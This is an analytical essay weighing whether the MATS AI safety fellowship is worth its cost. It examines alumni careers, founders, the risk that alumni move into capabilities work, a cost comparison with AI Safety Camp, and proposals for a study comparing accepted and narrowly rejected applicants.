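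Clay's data on movement between fellowships are more reliable because they required less judgement. Of the 218 people from MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship before, and 6.9% went on to another, compared with 11.1% across all nine fellowships. MATS therefore seems to come later in people's careers than most of the others, and its alumni seem to need a further programme less often.

In reply to a reader's question, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in the dataset, about 30, worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. That group could include people working in policy or operations as well as those developing new models, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.4% in the MATS survey. The dispute over the programme's worth is partly about whether such moves cancel out some of its benefit.

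### The founders

If about 250 people finished MATS before 2025, Kidd's 10% is about 25 founders. They may have started fewer than 25 organisations, since several alumni may have founded one together. Kidd counted founders of "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include people who started a team inside an existing company. The Summer 2026 advertisement uses a narrower category, describing around 10% of alumni as co-founders of AI safety start-ups, and names six such start-ups: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

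The strongest case is Apollo, which its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in the appeal "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". An anonymous respondent to the 2024 survey wrote much the same, but the two statements may come from the same person or from colleagues, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Hobbhahn has also been a MATS mentor and is presumably well disposed towards it. Still, a founder knows better than almost anyone how the organisation began, and his claim is much more definite than a survey answer of "possibly". It doesn't tell us what Apollo's founders would have done instead, which might also have been useful.

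The testimony from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, is weaker evidence of this kind. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus who stayed in AI safety, calls the programme "my number one recommendation" for people considering work in the field, but that is not the same as saying that Timaeus owes its existence to MATS.

In early 2026, Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, why he thought the founders had succeeded. He said that funders of new safety organisations rely heavily on references from leading researchers, which MATS alumni can get from their mentors, and that alumni leave with research they can show to funders. But he also said that alumni were "overdetermined to be great researchers", meaning that they had so much in their favour that they would probably have done well anyway. If he is right on both points, MATS helped these founders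 win funders' trust, and some of them would have started something without it.

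## Whether the programme is worth its cost

MATS could place most of its alumni in AI safety and still be a poor use of money, if they would have entered the field without it or if a cheaper programme could achieve the same result. It could also do harm by training people who go on to make AI more powerful. Critics have raised all of these concerns, and Kidd has answered most of them.

### Whether it does harm

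An influential 2022 memo warned that "mass movement building" would dilute AI safety and make its work worse. Kidd replied to this kind of criticism on behalf of MATS in a May 2023 post, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*.

One complaint was that training programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs for. Kidd answered that some alumni create jobs for others, and three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo. He also expected new employers and funders to enter the field. He counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-related work there or gained skills for a later job in alignment, a standard that almost anyone could meet.

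The job shortage looks more serious now. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year (quoted in Thomas-Walters, 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*). Kidd puts the entire field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Even if many of these fellows have jobs or degrees to go back to, the field can't absorb nearly that many people every year without growing very fast. Kidd wants that growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), he criticised grantmakers for holding back young organisations and pointed out that the leading AI companies had grown two- or threefold a year since the memo without seeming to worry about dilution. That is a good reason for urgency, but it doesn't show that a small research field could grow at the same rate without losing quality.

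Training people who end up in capabilities work would be worse than training people who end up unemployed. Kidd thought most scholars would have worked in AI even without MATS, since the typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. MATS also tried to deter people who only wanted a career in AI. It advertised mainly in places where people already discussed AI safety, paid much less than an industry internship, and expected applicants to know the field. But the better MATS is at choosing people already committed to safety, the more of them would probably have gone into safety without it, which weakens the case for the programme.

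Kidd also guessed that one more median scholar working on safety would offset five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things that matter little, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy discoveries left. If even the low end of his range is right, the programme would break even with five out of six scholars going into capabilities, so hardly any career data could count against it.

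The argument is weak because it relies on the median. MATS alumni have unusual technical ability and often know people at frontier labs, so those who leave safety may well end up where capabilities work matters most. If each of them did five times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, one scholar in six going into capabilities would cancel out the safety work of the other five.

In a 2026 discussion, a reader defended Kidd's view with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS sends another 500 to each, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The reader considered this much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of all scholars would go into capabilities.

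The example does show how neglected safety is, because adding 500 people to each group enlarges safety by half and capabilities by a twentieth. But the same argument would justify sending 900 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety, since that would also improve the ratio, to about 9.9:1. And if the main danger is that powerful AI will arrive before anyone is ready, adding 500 people to build it is harmful whatever the ratio. Another participant doubted that the two groups could be separated, since research that makes current models more reliable can also speed up capabilities. Kidd has acknowledged a version of this problem: people in the field disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, has been good or bad for safety.

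In the 2026 discussion, a MATS representative put the break-even point at closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but accepted ten as reasonable. The representative also reported that the programme's career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, down from about 35 to one in the 2024 alumni survey. At eight to one, MATS does net harm only if the average alumnus in capabilities does more than eight times as much harm as the average alumnus in safety does good. That seems unlikely, but a proper calculation would count only the people whose careers MATS changed, and nobody knows how many there are in either group.

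In his 2023 post, Kidd also responded to the concern that scholars would adopt their mentors' opinions uncritically. He pointed out that scholars spent far more time with each other than with their mentors, had to justify their projects in their research plans, and sometimes switched mentors. One reader thought the time scholars spent with each other was the real problem, because newcomers who learn mainly from other newcomers are a source of naive ideas. MATS replied that it rarely accepted anyone without a mentor.

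### The comparison with AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which people propose research projects and newcomers join them. In January 2024 it had 130 participants on 26 projects and no funding, and its organisers warned that this edition might be the last. Hobbhahn, who had attended both programmes, supported its appeal in a comment. He said he had done no research on the question, but he thought the camp had less impact than MATS and was "probably about ~50x cheaper", so it was clearly worth continuing.

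The appeal included an estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. Hobbhahn had guessed that MATS was 50 times as expensive as the camp. A reader multiplied the estimate by 50, got $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher for MATS, and asked Hobbhahn whether he still believed his guess. One of the organisers replied that Hobbhahn had probably meant the cost per participant. The camp spent $600 to $3,000 per participant, and the organiser guessed that MATS spent about $50,000. Those figures make MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive, so Hobbhahn's guess was reasonable.

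The estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 came from Arb Research, a consultancy the organisers had commissioned. Arb looked at 101 people from three earlier online camps and found 21 who had published work related to AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. It then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whom the camp had plausibly brought into AI safety. Arb settled on a range of 5–10%.

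A camp with 100 participants produces five new researchers at the 5% rate and ten at a rate of 10%. If the camp's budget is $60,000, each new researcher costs $12,000 at the lower rate and $6,000 at the higher one. If the budget is $300,000, the costs are $60,000 and $30,000.

All of these figures depend on the conversion rate, which is shaky. Arb had no comparison group to show what the eight people would have done without the camp, and Arb's directors were camp alumni. In Arb's survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the rate falls to four of the 249 people, or 1.6%, and the cost rises to between $37,500 and $187,500 per researcher.

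Arb had measured conversion, which means bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Kidd objected that MATS was mainly trying to accelerate people, bringing them in sooner or better prepared. He argued that, because mentors were so scarce and training so slow, much of the value lay in getting people trained faster.

A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 gives some support to the idea that people usually discover the field elsewhere and come to MATS later. The respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that only six of the 329 listed SERI MATS among the four main influences on their careers, compared with 82 who listed a university group. MATS was still small and new, and the sample was not representative, but the result is what one would expect if the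 idea were true. Kidd's own career also fits it. He took part in the programme's first run, and when Bergal asked what had influenced him most, he put his university's effective altruism group first, SERI MATS's reading group fifth and its research phase seventh.

Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, agreed that the two programmes did different things. She recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but said it could not expand much because it relied on a small pool of well-known mentors. The camp accepted less experienced project leaders and so had room for people MATS had missed, some of whom got into MATS later.

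This overlap makes it hard to divide the credit. Lucius Bushnaq, an Apollo researcher who gave the camp €5,000, said he might never have gone into AI safety without it, and thought four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended. MATS also counts Apollo as one of its successes. Both claims may be right, but if each programme divides its budget by every success it contributed to, both will understate their cost per success.

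### What an added researcher might cost

Nobody has measured what share of MATS scholars would have stayed out of AI safety without the programme, so the shares in this table are illustrative. The middle column uses the $40,800 Kidd quoted as the cost of one more scholar in 2026, and the last uses the rough average of $59,000 per scholar implied by Open Philanthropy's reported 2025 grant.

| Share of scholars added to the field | Cost per added researcher at $40,800 each | At $59,000 each |
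|---|---|---|
| 10% | $408,000 | $590,000 |
| 25% | $163,200 | $236,000 |
| 50% | $81,600 | $118,000 |

A single place at MATS costs more than Arb's figure of $30,000 per new researcher for the camp, so MATS can't match the camp on this measure even if every scholar is an addition to the field. Anyone who cares only about the number of new researchers should probably fund the camp. The case for MATS has to depend on factors that the table doesn't include.

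If MATS added nobody to the field but got every scholar into it six months early, then at $40,800 per scholar, each extra year of research would cost $81,600, excluding the researcher's salary. Arb estimated that grants for an independent safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year, so MATS would look like an expensive way to buy research. Kidd thought such comparisons were misleading, because a funder can't pay good researchers who haven't yet been trained.

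The table also treats all researchers as equally good. If MATS makes someone a noticeably better researcher for the next ten years, that could easily matter more than a six-month head start.

If a few scholars account for most of the impact, it is especially important to know whether MATS helped them. A critic of the camp argued that Arb should have estimated the value of the research its alumni produced, because a handful of people produce most of what matters. If one scholar in a cohort of 60 is responsible for half of its impact, whether MATS helped that scholar matters as much as whether it helped the other 59 combined.

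Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence. Jesse Hoogland makes a smaller claim for Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. He says something like it would probably have come about anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Successes on Apollo's scale are rare, and a donor can't estimate from a couple of examples how often to expect one. If MATS reliably produced another Apollo every year or two, it would hardly matter whether an added researcher cost $80,000 or $400,000.

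### The missing comparison group

The most obvious way to find out what scholars would have done without MATS is to look at the applicants it narrowly rejected. On 7 September 2026, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, published an audit of 17 training programmes on the EA Forum. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their main results, and none had decided before a cohort began how to measure success.

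Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but was struck by its finding that roughly a third of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research, so MATS might be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect", meaning that its alumni may do well because it picks people who would have done well anyway.

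That suspicion is reasonable, but the stipend answers are weak evidence for it. Someone may be willing to work unpaid because they have no other way to get a good mentor, in which case MATS is making a large difference. Motivation also does not guarantee success, since many capable people struggle to enter the field.

Thomas-Walters also asked whom employers would otherwise have hired. If a MATS alumnus takes a job that someone equally good would have filled, the field gains nothing from the placement, even if the alumnus would not have got the job without MATS. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. If MATS was decisive for 25% of scholars, but half of those took jobs that someone equally good would have filled, only 12.5% of scholars would be real additions to the field, and the cost of each addition would double to $326,400.

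The problem is probably worst for junior research jobs, because Żurek found that senior mentors, managers and grantmakers were scarcer. It matters less for alumni who start organisations, since they create jobs instead of competing for them. Thomas-Walters also accepted a reader's point that programmes save employers time by screening candidates, even when the programmes add nobody to the field.

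Thomas-Walters proposed measuring the effect on applicants with a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 80 out of 100. Applicants who score 79 and 81 are probably about equally promising, but only those with 81 get in. If the share working in AI safety jumps sharply at 80, the programme probably caused the jump. Thomas-Walters suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of this online without a survey, though the programmes would need consent or a documented legal basis for using the old applications.

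With only 30 people on each side of the cutoff, the study could easily miss a real effect. If 60% of those accepted and 40% of those rejected were working in the field, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 25. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended combining data from several programmes. At MATS, there may also be no single cutoff, because each mentor selects separately and an applicant one mentor narrowly rejected might have been accepted by another. The study would have to compare applicants to the same mentor and leave out anyone who got in elsewhere in the programme.

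### Kidd's replies

Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them. He suspected that its staff would evaluate MATS better than most outsiders, because the job requires a detailed understanding of AI safety. One reader objected that a grantmaker's job is to choose between the options in front of it, which is different from measuring a programme's effects. The investigations may well be good, but donors can't check them, and Coefficient Giving would be judging its own grants.

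Another commenter suggested a randomised trial in which, for one cohort, MATS would choose among its best applicants by lottery. Kidd thought this would do more harm than good. The best mentors, who are unpaid, might leave if MATS assigned them people they did not want. The results that matter most, such as new organisations and senior appointments, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters.

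These objections to a lottery are serious, but they hardly apply to the study Thomas-Walters proposed, which would use decisions MATS has already made. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, that study would not force a scholar on any mentor or make any cohort worse. Applicants to the 2022 and 2023 cohorts passed the 18-month mark long ago, so nobody would have to wait for results, which is a reason to use the existing data if time is short.

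The commenter who suggested the lottery agreed that MATS should do the retrospective study, but worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a favourable result. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the definitions and methods before anyone looked at the data, and having someone classify the careers without knowing who had been accepted.

A study of applicants near the cutoff may miss the people who matter most. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that its courses existed mostly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who often achieved more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected would not show how much the course helped those three.

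Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff. That is plausible if the benefit of MATS is getting someone a first job. It is less convincing for someone like Hobbhahn, who had a research grant before MATS and says the programme gave him time to develop an agenda and find the people to start Apollo with.

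The disagreement depends partly on whether selectors can recognise the best people in advance. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who later did best had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If selection is that unreliable, some of the best people will be close to the cutoff, although a small study would probably include only one or two of them. The commenter from ML4Good, however, had never seen anyone who barely got in turn out to be among the best.

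Thomas-Walters accepted that the study could help decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but might not be enough to decide whether it should exist. The first question is the relevant one for the donors Kidd appealed to on Manifund and the EA Forum, because he was asking them to pay for extra places, which go to people near the cutoff. Coefficient Giving pays for most of the cohort, so it has more reason to care about the top scholars.
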